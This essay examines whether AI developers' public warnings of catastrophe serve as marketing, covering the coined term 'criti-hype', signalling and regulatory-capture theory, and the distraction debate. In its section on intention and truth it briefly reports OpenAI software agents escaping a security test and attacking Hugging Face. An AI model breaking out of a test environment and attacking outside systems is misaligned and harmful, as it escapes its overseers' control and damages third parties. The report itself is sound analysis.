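# Criti-hype: whether AI developers' warnings of catastrophe work as marketing

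## The charge and the word criti-hype

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts and repeats its sellers' inflated claims about what the technology can do. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 to describe a bad habit among critics. Writers have since applied it to the sellers themselves, particularly companies that build artificial intelligence. Leaders of several of these companies say in public that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A doom warning is a statement of this kind from an AI company or its leaders, and critics charge that these warnings work as marketing.

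Two companies dominate the dispute. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a vice-president of OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Both are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The fear of catastrophe predates their products and was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought, as Richard Seymour recounts in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

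The best-known doom warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and classed that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed it, including Altman, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

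The argument flared up again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Coxon put the chance of extinction at about 10 per cent, and Amodei publicly agreed (O'Connell, 2026, *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10 per cent for the next decade.

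Few firms talk this way about what they sell. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked readers to imagine a glossy Ford paper that describes how its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, then regrets that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison shows how odd the warnings are, but the marketing charge depends on a difference it leaves out. AI customers pay for capability, whereas nobody buys a truck for its ability to catch fire. By the companies' own account, the capability that would make an AI system dangerous is much the same as the one that makes it useful.

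### Vinsel's original complaint

Vinsel's essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, was partly a complaint about fellow academics. Entrepreneurs and publicity offices promise that some technology will soon transform society, and the critics he had in mind accept the prediction but say the change will be harmful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes Vinsel's remark that it is as if these critics "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". Such criticism "both feeds and feeds on hype", because critics repeat claims about what a technology can do without checking them, which makes the claims look independently confirmed to the public. Vinsel also connected the habit to research funding. Since the 1990s, university researchers had won grants to study the risks of one emerging technology after another,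 and many of them, though he allowed not all, repeated the industry's most dramatic forecasts.

He first targeted criticism of social media, including Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and *The Social Dilemma*, a docudrama that Netflix released in September 2020. In *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, Loeb identifies Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, as the closest the film has to a central character. Taylor Owen, who hosts the podcast Machines Like Us and largely agreed with Zuboff, has described her and Harris as convinced that big technology companies possess a "super weapon" that changes how people think and act.

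In a summary that Boing Boing (2020) published before Vinsel coined "criti-hype", the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow located the danger in monopoly power and dismissed the idea of AI-enhanced brainwashing. He later adopted the word, and in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, from April 2022, he explained how criti-hype makes companies money. Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium by claiming that their advertisements control behaviour. When Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" for radicalising people, he gave that claim a former president's authority, and salespeople could quote him.

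Doctorow accused Obama of not looking at the evidence for the claim, and looked at it himself. In an experiment on 61 million users, Facebook got about 280,000 people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, which is less than half of one per cent. He thought it entirely possible that the companies believed they had a mind-control ray, so even in its first form the complaint did not depend on their lying.

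### The word changes sides

Vinsel described the seller and the critic as different people, but later writers treated them as the same. Vice, introducing a podcast interview with Vinsel, applied the term criti-hype to talk of an artificial general intelligence that fires all the nuclear missiles, and added that people tell you such things "when they're selling something". The technology journalist Brian Merchant made the same connection without using the term. In a newspaper column that Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes, he argued that OpenAI need not worry about scaring customers away, because it was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises".

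By October 2026 the new sense had its own definition. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) defined criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Seymour quotes Vinsel's wording and applies it directly to people inside Anthropic.

The old and new senses apply to different people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), do not sell a chatbot. If their picture of AI is inflated, they fit Vinsel's definition but not Jones's. Under both definitions, the claim must go beyond the facts, as the words "inflated" and "hyperbolic" imply. Anyone who calls a doom warning criti-hype is therefore taking a position on what AI can do, and has to defend that position separately from any claim about the speaker's motives.

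### Four claims inside one accusation

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called the 2023 sentence "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Like Baker, critics often combine several accusations. There are at least four: that the speakers do not believe their warnings, that the warnings advertise what the product can do, that they invite regulation that suits the companies, and that they divert attention from harms AI already causes.

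Few critics accuse AI developers of insincerity. Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, comes closest. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reported his argument that AI companies have no lasting protection from competitors, and so "they're trying to manufacture a crisis". In The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, a policy scholar at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay called the choice between immense wealth and existential threat "a cynical misdirection". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wavered, describing the 2023 warnings as "a form of bluffing" but then telling Popular Science of the signatories, "They mean well. Most of them."

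Others reject the charge outright. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, attributes to the laboratories an ideological commitment to superintelligence, so he faults them for believing too much. Critics had also accused Elon Musk of raising alarms about AI to sell more of his own products. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made that argument. The gift is decent evidence that Musk meant what he said, but it has no bearing on whether his alarms increased sales.

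The most common charge is that these warnings serve as advertising, and it is also the one on which critics most nearly agree. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) uses the term "doom marketing" for apocalyptic talk that conveys "the sheer power of the technology" to investors, partners, consumers and the state. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and cites two models that their makers held back as too dangerous, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Mythos in 2026. She also gives a psychological reason, that speakers earn trust by admitting a weakness.

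Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that only an extraordinarily powerful technology could justify the sums investors have put into AI, and that a machine able to end civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". Vineet Nayar, the former head of the Indian technology firm HCL, likewise tied the warnings to "trillion-dollar valuations" in an interview covered in Business Today's *'Sher aaya, sher aaya'*. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) add in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the warnings also appeal to people AI companies hope to hire, because work on a technology that could decide humanity's fate sounds important and prestigious.

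These arguments all rest on plausibility. Each writer names an audience that the warnings might impress, but none measures how that audience responds. Olson says the strategy has "worked brilliantly", but she does not compare a company that issues warnings with one that doesn't.

The claim about regulation comes in two versions that contradict each other. In one, the companies want strict rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply with them. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests. People inside or close to the industry favour this version. Eisman holds it, and Andrew Ng, who helped to launch the Google Brain research team, partly agrees. Ng said in September 2026 that "this wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes", meaning publicity and influence over regulation. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief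 AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. In an essay that year, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared chief executives who ask for AI rules to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. David Sacks later made a similar accusation against Anthropic from the White House.

In the other version, the companies want weak rules or none. Bode writes in *Selling You The End Of The World* that doomsday scenarios frighten lawmakers into passing laws that free AI firms from "oversight, ethics, and accountability". The IIT Bombay scholar read the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, as an unspoken request that governments let the industry regulate itself. Bristow and colleagues describe a strategy between the two versions, in which a company can appear to call for regulation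 but direct the call at hypothetical future systems, so that its present products escape regulation. A record of what the companies lobbied for could support one of these versions and count against another. The bare claim that they want "favourable" rules is consistent with all of them, so almost no evidence could disprove it.

The last of the four is the distraction hypothesis, that attention to extinction reduces attention to AI's present harms. It comes mainly from scholars of AI ethics. DAIR, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded to the March 2023 letter by saying that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Baker listed some of these harms, including biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and the climate damage from computing. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Prospect, fears that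 if regulators plan for a fantasy "we lose sight of where the real power lies". Seymour makes the same case, according to the summary in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026). His examples include employers who use the prospect of automation to hold down wages before the machines can do the work.

Vinsel himself has moved in this direction. In 2024 he urged researchers to start from "the pains of ordinary human beings happening right now" and to ask only afterwards which technologies play a part. Neil Selwyn, who studies technology in education, discusses that advice in National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* and admits to the temptation in his own field, where it is easy to add to the critiques of emotion-detecting classroom software without checking how many schools use any. (Hardly any do.)

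The drafting of the European Union's AI Act shows what distraction might look like in practice. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) recounts that early drafts treated emotion-reading software as a tool of mass manipulation, until campaigners shifted the text's focus to the harm such software does now. The example only partly supports the distraction hypothesis, because the campaigners succeeded.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied to the critics in 2023 that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. Merchant, who sides with the critics, raises a more awkward objection. He is sure that AI will not exterminate humanity, but he thinks the fear of it may strengthen the movement against the big technology companies. If he is right, attention to extinction can add to attention to present harms. Whether it raises or lowers that attention overall,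 and by how much, has to be measured.

### Intention, effect and truth

The claim that the warnings are insincere is about what the speakers believe, while the claims about advertising, regulation and distraction are about the warnings' effects. Whether AI could kill everyone is a third question. Much of the quarrel of autumn 2026 consisted of people answering one kind of claim with another.

Coxon wrote in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio answered that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that the doomsday talk is part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Coxon was describing his intention and Serazio was describing an effect, so both can be right. A statement has a marketing function if it raises demand, investment or prestige, whether or not the speaker intends it to. A warning can be sincere and true and still have a marketing function.

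Intention includes both belief and motive, which are easy to confuse. An executive may believe that AI endangers humanity and still choose to say so in the week of a product launch because the remark will draw coverage. A researcher may speak purely from conviction while the employer decides whether to discourage, tolerate or promote the statement, so an employee's sincerity is weak evidence about the company's motives. Seymour, who accepts that Hubinger is sincere, still reasonably asks why such a senior employee would make a statement with the company's apparent approval.

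Seymour argues that the extinction scenario rests on a mistake. He says a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may say that it "wants" something as shorthand for a regular pattern in its output, but the extinction scenario depends on treating that shorthand as a real cause that can produce further wants, such as self-preservation. He may be right about what such systems are, but that isn't enough to dismiss the danger, because software can do damage without wanting to. In July 2026 OpenAI's software agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts machine learning resources. Seymour's answer, as Internazionale reports it, is that the programs did what their operators had set them up to do, with the safety restrictions loosened. That rules out a rebellion, but the break-in still happened. Human extinction is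 a far greater harm than a break-in, and the incident does not show that one could lead to the other.

Olson is more selective and judges each warning separately, which seems better than giving one verdict on all warnings of catastrophe. She wrote that outsiders could hardly judge Anthropic's warnings about Mythos without access to the model, but that predictions of mass unemployment already fit poorly with labour statistics.

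Some critics think it is a trap to argue about whether the hype is accurate. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype concentrates power and money in the AI industry and weakens democratic control, and that it would do so even if it described AI correctly. He therefore wants opponents to contest the industry's legitimacy, whereas others would teach the public how the technology works. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, worry that "declaring AI doomerism advertising" is a dangerously inadequate way to understand the industry. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) reports that Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, declined to play along when an interviewer asked her to name the most overhyped technology. Bristow and colleagues report a milder view among some ethics researchers, who want their counterparts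 in AI safety to concede that talk of extinction benefits the companies "regardless of the validity of that concern".

The charge that warnings of catastrophe work as marketing is coherent as a claim about their effects, and a critic can make it without arguing over whether the warnings are technically sound. It is less useful to someone deciding how to respond to a warning. A government that ignored a true warning because the speaker stood to profit from it would have made a serious mistake, even if it was right about the profit.

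### Critics who want opposite policies

Critics who agree that doom warnings are marketing do not agree on what to do about them. The linguist Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists defer to industry insiders. She calls for "many different kinds of expertise to counter the power being amassed by tech companies". DAIR wants regulators to enforce transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labour practices. The IIT Bombay scholar would regulate AI "like we do any other" technology. Newport wants outside intervention because he does not expect the laboratories to reform themselves.

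Ng is just as scornful of extinction talk, but he wants the industry to get on with practical engineering problems such as testing and cybersecurity. Asianet Newsable places his remarks beside those of opponents of a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks competition and legal liability give companies enough reason to be careful, and Donald Trump has called concerns about AI "a hoax". People who see the warnings as a sales pitch therefore disagree about whether governments should rein in the companies or leave them alone. They disagree because they already had different opinions of the industry before anyone issued a warning.

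Conversely, people who share an opponent can disagree about the danger. Eight days before it ran Seymour's essay, the socialist magazine Jacobin published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats existential risk from AI as real and blames it on the concentrated power of the companies building AI.

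## Why a company might call its own product dangerous

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of public statements by the world's largest companies, estimates that 62 per cent of the top 1,000 acknowledge no AI risks. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledge the most risks. They may know more about them than a bank or a supermarket does, or they may have something to gain. A seller can profit from speaking badly of its own product in several ways, and most criticisms of doom warnings depend on one of them.

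### A warning as a clue to capability

Investors and customers cannot see how good a company's next model will be, so they look for clues. Suppose an investor thinks a firm is equally likely to have a strong product or a weak one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The investor also believes that 60 per cent of strong firms issue warnings, against 30 per cent of weak ones. Out of 100 strong firms and 100 weak ones, 60 strong firms and 30 weak firms will warn. Two thirds of the firms that warn are strong, so a warning should raise the investor's estimate from 50 to 67 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

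P(strong | warning) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

The investor can also learn from a firm's silence. Forty strong firms and 70 weak ones stay quiet, so the estimated chance that a silent firm is strong falls to 36 per cent. This gives weak firms a reason to start warning. If 60 per cent of weak firms warn, half of the firms that warn are weak, so the estimate for a firm that warns stays at 50 per cent and the investor learns nothing from the warning.

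The whole effect comes from the gap between 60 and 30. There is some reason to expect a gap, because a firm whose model can break into computer networks has more to warn about than a firm whose model can't. But the weaker firm can publish the same warning. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk, meaning that it is free to make, binds nobody, and can't be verified by outsiders.

Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker has a reason to be honest. *The Confidence Game* (2026) surveys models of this kind, including some in which the speaker incurs a penalty for lying. In a model from 1985, a speaker who deals repeatedly with the same listener may be more honest to build credibility. An AI company that hopes to sell to the same customers for decades is in roughly that position, but a start-up trying to close one very large funding round may not be.

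### When bluffing costs too much

A costly signal is a statement or act that persuades because it would be too expensive for someone without the quality it claims. Expense alone is not enough. Say that a reputation for strength is worth $10 million to any firm, and that a warning costs any firm $4 million in nervous customers. Strong and weak firms both come out $6 million ahead by warning, so both warn. The signal separates them only under this condition:

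cost to a strong firm < gain from a reputation for strength < cost to a weak firm

Outside testing can make a warning cost a weak firm more than a strong one. Suppose that independent evaluators expose half of the weak firms that bluff, and that exposure costs a firm $20 million in cancelled contracts and lost reputation. A weak firm that warns now expects to pay $4 million plus half of $20 million, or $14 million, for a gain of $10 million, so it does better to keep quiet. A strong firm has no bluff to expose and still pays $4 million. With these numbers, bluffing loses money on average once the chance of exposure passes 30 per cent.

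Evaluators cannot check whether a model's successors will end civilisation, though they can check whether the model itself breaks into a test network. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises about a future too distant and vague for anyone to verify them now, and argues that this keeps attention and investment coming. Investors can even present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty by saying it reduces the risk to humanity's survival.

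That argument is hard to reconcile with the signalling model. If the chance of exposure is close to zero, a careful listener should give the claim very little weight. Deep hype must therefore work on people who are not careful, or on people who need only a small chance of a very large return. Venture capitalists fit the second description, so the argument is plausible, but Belsunces Gonçalves relies on industry leaders' statements and does not measure how investors responded to them.

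Policy analysts define costly signals a little differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term for statements or actions that make the sender lose something if it backs down or fails to deliver. The loss can come from breaking a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, or from money already spent on testing facilities. It can also come later, as with continuing verification, or shrink over time, as with investment in interpretable models. A bare statement that AI might kill everyone involves none of these losses, because the speaker has promised nothing and so has nothing to back down from. A company could turn it into a costly signal by adding a promise, such as not to release any model that fails a named outside test.

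Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to developers' claims that their work benefits society, and concludes that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. Listeners need to see that companies which make the declarations also behave differently. But the sacrifices needed to make a signal credible may be too great for a company that wants to stay competitive. Rosenstock adds that one public statement can signal different things to different people. An investor may take a warning of catastrophe as evidence that the product is powerful, while a regulator takes it as evidence that the company is conscientious.

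### Why admitting a drawback can build trust

The regulator in that example is responding to apparent candour. A two-sided message is a persuasive message that admits a drawback of what it promotes. Listeners expect sellers to praise their goods, so they learn little from praise about whether a seller is honest. An admission is more surprising, and honesty is an obvious explanation for it. If honest sellers admit a certain flaw four times as often as dishonest ones, the admission multiplies the odds that the seller is honest by four. The listener may then also believe the seller's other claims more readily. Once dishonest sellers learn to make the same admissions, the advantage disappears, as it did when weak firms copied the warnings.

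A company can also admit a drawback to answer it before its critics do. Customers who have already heard about the problem, together with a reply, may be less shaken when somebody else brings it up. In AI, the usual reply is that it is better for a careful company to build the technology before a careless one does. Bristow and colleagues summarise the critics' view of the message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". They also mention a widespread bias towards seeing pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive. Media companies benefit from that bias too, so journalists have their own reasons to repeat a frightening claim.

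Admitting a drawback is most likely to earn trust when the drawback really counts against the product. An estate agent who mentions that a flat is noisy admits a real flaw, whereas a job applicant who confesses to working too hard is describing a strength. Warnings of catastrophe fall between these cases, because a chance of killing everyone is about as bad a flaw as a product could have, but it also implies that the product is powerful. Admitting that a chatbot often makes things up has no such benefit. A company that uses candour to earn trust would therefore be expected to admit mundane failings as readily as frightening ones, while a company that wants to advertise power would be expected to prefer the frightening ones.

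### Rules that hurt rivals more

A company can also profit from fear of its product if that fear leads to regulation that favors it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a powerful industry would ask the state for rules rather than cash because new firms would rush in to share the cash, whereas limits on entry keep the gains for existing firms. As an example, he noted that America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

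Industries also seek rules that handicap substitutes for what they sell. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Stigler's famous generalisation was probably too sweeping. A critique in ProMarket calls it an overclaim, and Stigler himself allowed for exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that readers now associate with it.

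Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view, that rules can improve health or safety overall and still harm competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators. Likewise, many smaller banks left the market because of the administrative costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010.

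A hypothetical law might impose a fixed compliance cost by requiring every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on audits and paperwork. Another version might exempt firms with annual revenue below $500 million. These figures are again invented.

| Firm's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
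| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the law is a minor burden for the giant but could easily put the small firm out of business. The exemption spares the small firm any cost and gives it a slight advantage over both larger competitors. The giant still has an advantage over the billion-dollar challenger, so a size threshold removes only one of the two barriers. It also gives a firm with revenue of $490 million a reason not to grow.

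Stigler's own theory helps explain why lawmakers write such exemptions, since he thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. The American oil import quotas of 1959, for example, equalled 11.4 per cent of daily input for the smallest refineries and 3.8 per cent for the largest. This suggests a test of a large AI developer's motives. A developer that wants to keep small rivals out should oppose exemptions for them, or at least try to narrow them. If it supports a generous exemption, it must want something else, perhaps public safety or a mild law in place of a harsher one.

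Andreessen's comparison of AI executives to bootleggers comes from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers who supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because the closures helped them sell more alcohol. Baptists lobbied hard for the same laws out of conviction.

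In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude", but it is still a useful, if limited, guide to the AI debate. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists wrong about alcohol. A company may likewise profit from a law that safety campaigners want for good reasons. An executive who warns of doom and then asks for regulation is harder to classify, because that person makes the Baptists' argument and may also profit as the bootleggers did.

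Companies may not need to spread the fear themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a cycle in which a new technology inspires wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches established firms. A few large companies have much to gain from shaping the law, while its burden is spread thinly over everyone else. Dickinson, a law professor, prefers to rely on existing general law, so he is not neutral. But if he is right, established AI companies could benefit from public fear that film-makers or academics had started, and that alone would not show that the companies had planned anything.

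### Does talk of extinction push out present harms?

A company facing lawsuits over copyright or biased decisions might prefer to talk about catastrophe. The strongest version of the distraction hypothesis assumes that companies have this motive, but warnings of catastrophe could draw attention away from such problems even if no company intended them to.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from sources that include an editorial in Nature, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by Gebru. They reject it, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter. Their version runs as follows:

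1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
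3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to show that a premise is false or unsupported. For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this growth, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. ChatGPT probably does account for most of the increase, but the warnings could also have made a smaller contribution. The researchers argue more convincingly that extra investment need not distract from present harms, since some of it could pay for work on them.

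Technology executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, as they are in many policy debates, because they are rich and powerful. Academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they deny that talk of extinction is the cause, because companies in many industries ask to regulate themselves.

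Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on how companies frame the discussion is weaker. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm during a scandal, but not what its lobbyists talk about in an ordinary week. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If the allegation is true, OpenAI was hardly trying to spread as much alarm as possible, but it may have wanted to choose who raised the alarm and about what.

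They also mention deepfake bills that California's governor signed, a bill on catastrophic risk that he vetoed, and a Biden executive order that covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These cases count against the claim that politicians think only about future AI, but they do not show whether the same politicians would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues also dispute the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum. Concern about extinction may lead people to think about other AI risks, and interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased. They concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, removing bias from training data might help with present harms but do nothing about a future system that escapes human control.

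On balance they seem right that the strong claim lacks support. But their own evidence consists largely of trends and examples, and the distraction hypothesis is about how much attention present harms would have received without talk of extinction. If that attention rose by 20 per cent when it would otherwise have risen by 40 per cent, then talk of extinction did distract people. Only a comparison between people or places with different exposure to such talk could settle the matter.

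Diversion would also be risky for a company because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, frightened politicians may well regulate AI more strictly now instead of waiting for future systems.

### What a warning can cost

A warning can backfire in ways other than prompting regulation. Some customers will avoid a supplier that talks about mass death, especially in cautious industries such as banking and medicine. Employees may leave, as Coxon did, and applicants may decide they don't want to work on something that could kill their children.

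A warning can increase or reduce a company's legal risk. Lawyers for an injured person could quote it to show that the company foresaw the harm. But a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn, and American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose significant risks. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to publish warnings, although the warnings they recommend are usually dull.

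The largest potential cost of the warnings is a ban, and how much that matters to a company depends on how far the warnings raise the chance of one. Many defenders of the companies think the marketing charge is absurd, because people who really believed that AI was likely to kill everyone would have an overwhelming reason to shut the industry down. This is a good objection, but the warnings could still be profitable. If they raised the value of an imaginary $500 billion company by 2 per cent because investors thought its technology was stronger, the company would gain $10 billion. If they also added one percentage point to the chance of a ban that would make the company worthless, the expected loss would be about $5 billion, and the warnings would be profitable. If they added three points, the expected loss would be about $15 billion, and the company should have kept quiet. Nobody can estimate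 the chance of a ban that precisely, so the size of the possible loss doesn't by itself show that the warnings are bad business.

By this calculation, a warning would help a company most if it convinced people that the product is powerful but not that it will kill them. The company gains nothing if people dismiss the warning entirely, and they may demand a ban if they believe all of it. Any advertising benefit should therefore shrink, and perhaps reverse, as the public comes to take the danger literally. Rival developers would share the risk of a ban without getting the publicity, which gives them a commercial reason to dispute the warnings.

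### What a motive proves

Even if a company does profit from its warnings despite these drawbacks, that does not make the warnings false, just as an umbrella seller's forecast of rain can be right even though the seller has a motive to make it.

A speaker's motive affects how much weight the forecast deserves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real. A speaker with nothing to gain might warn 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent if it were not, so their warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 47 per cent. A speaker who profits from alarm might warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent if it were not, so their warning should raise the estimate to only about 14 per cent. If a speaker would give the warning whether or not the danger were real, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

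A speaker's strong motive to warn can make the warning worthless as evidence, but it can't by itself make the claim less likely than it seemed before the warning. For that, the speaker would have to be more likely to warn when the claim is false than when it is true. Eisman's theory implies this if one applies it to capability, since he thinks AI companies manufacture a crisis because they lack protection from competitors. On his view, investors should take a warning as a sign of weakness.

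A speaker's motive should lower trust most when listeners have to take the speaker's word, as they do when a company describes an unreleased model. Motive also matters more if the speaker loses nothing by being wrong, or tells lawmakers that a product is terrifying and customers that it is perfectly safe. It matters much less when the speaker offers a public argument that others can examine.

Agreement from people without a stake makes the companies' warnings more credible, provided those people reached their view independently of the companies. But few people have no stake at all. Academics need grants, as Vinsel complained, and campaigners need donations.

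Those who deny the danger deserve the same scrutiny. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if governments do not slow AI down. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products. That history makes AI companies' warnings more surprising, and so a little more credible, unless danger helps to sell AI in a way that it did not help to sell cigarettes.

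Warnings can also work as marketing without anyone intending them to. Rosenstock warns against treating every signal as a deliberate strategy, since a habit can spread through an industry when the people who have it do well. Suppose some founders fear AI and say so, while others do not, and investors and talented engineers prefer the fearful ones. After a few years, fearful founders would run the leading companies. Their warnings would have helped them succeed, even if all of them were sincere and none had planned a marketing campaign.

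### How to tell the explanations apart

A warning can serve several purposes, so evidence for one explanation rarely rules out the others. Evidence is useful where the explanations predict different things. A warning made before a company had anything to sell is hard to explain as advertising. A delay that loses money is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, unless the publicity was worth more than the delay cost. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main reason for the warnings.

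| Explanation | Who warns | When | Cost to the company | What it lobbies for | How audiences react | Do people without a stake agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Founders and staff, including some who leave | Before there is a product, and whenever the evidence worsens | Real losses that it could have avoided | Rules that bind itself as well as its rivals | No particular reaction | Some do, for reasons of their own |
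| Capability signal | Firms that sell powerful models or want to seem as if they do | Around launches and fundraising | Small, unless outsiders test the claim | No particular rules | They rate the product as stronger, and buy or invest more | No need for them to |
| Trust through candour | Firms that face distrustful customers | Alongside sales claims, before critics raise the problem | Some lost sales, including from admitting dull failings | No particular rules | They trust the company more, including on other subjects | No need for them to |
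| Barrier to rivals | Large, established firms | While lawmakers are drafting rules | Smaller than the cost to rivals | High fixed costs or licences, with few exemptions for small firms | They support rules that established firms can easily meet | Campaigners support the same rules |
| Diversion from present harms | Firms under pressure over present harms | During lawsuits, scandals and debates about current products | Small, because the danger lies in the future | Rules for future systems and few for current ones | They pay less attention to present harms | Experts on present harms mostly object |

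## What company leaders said, and when

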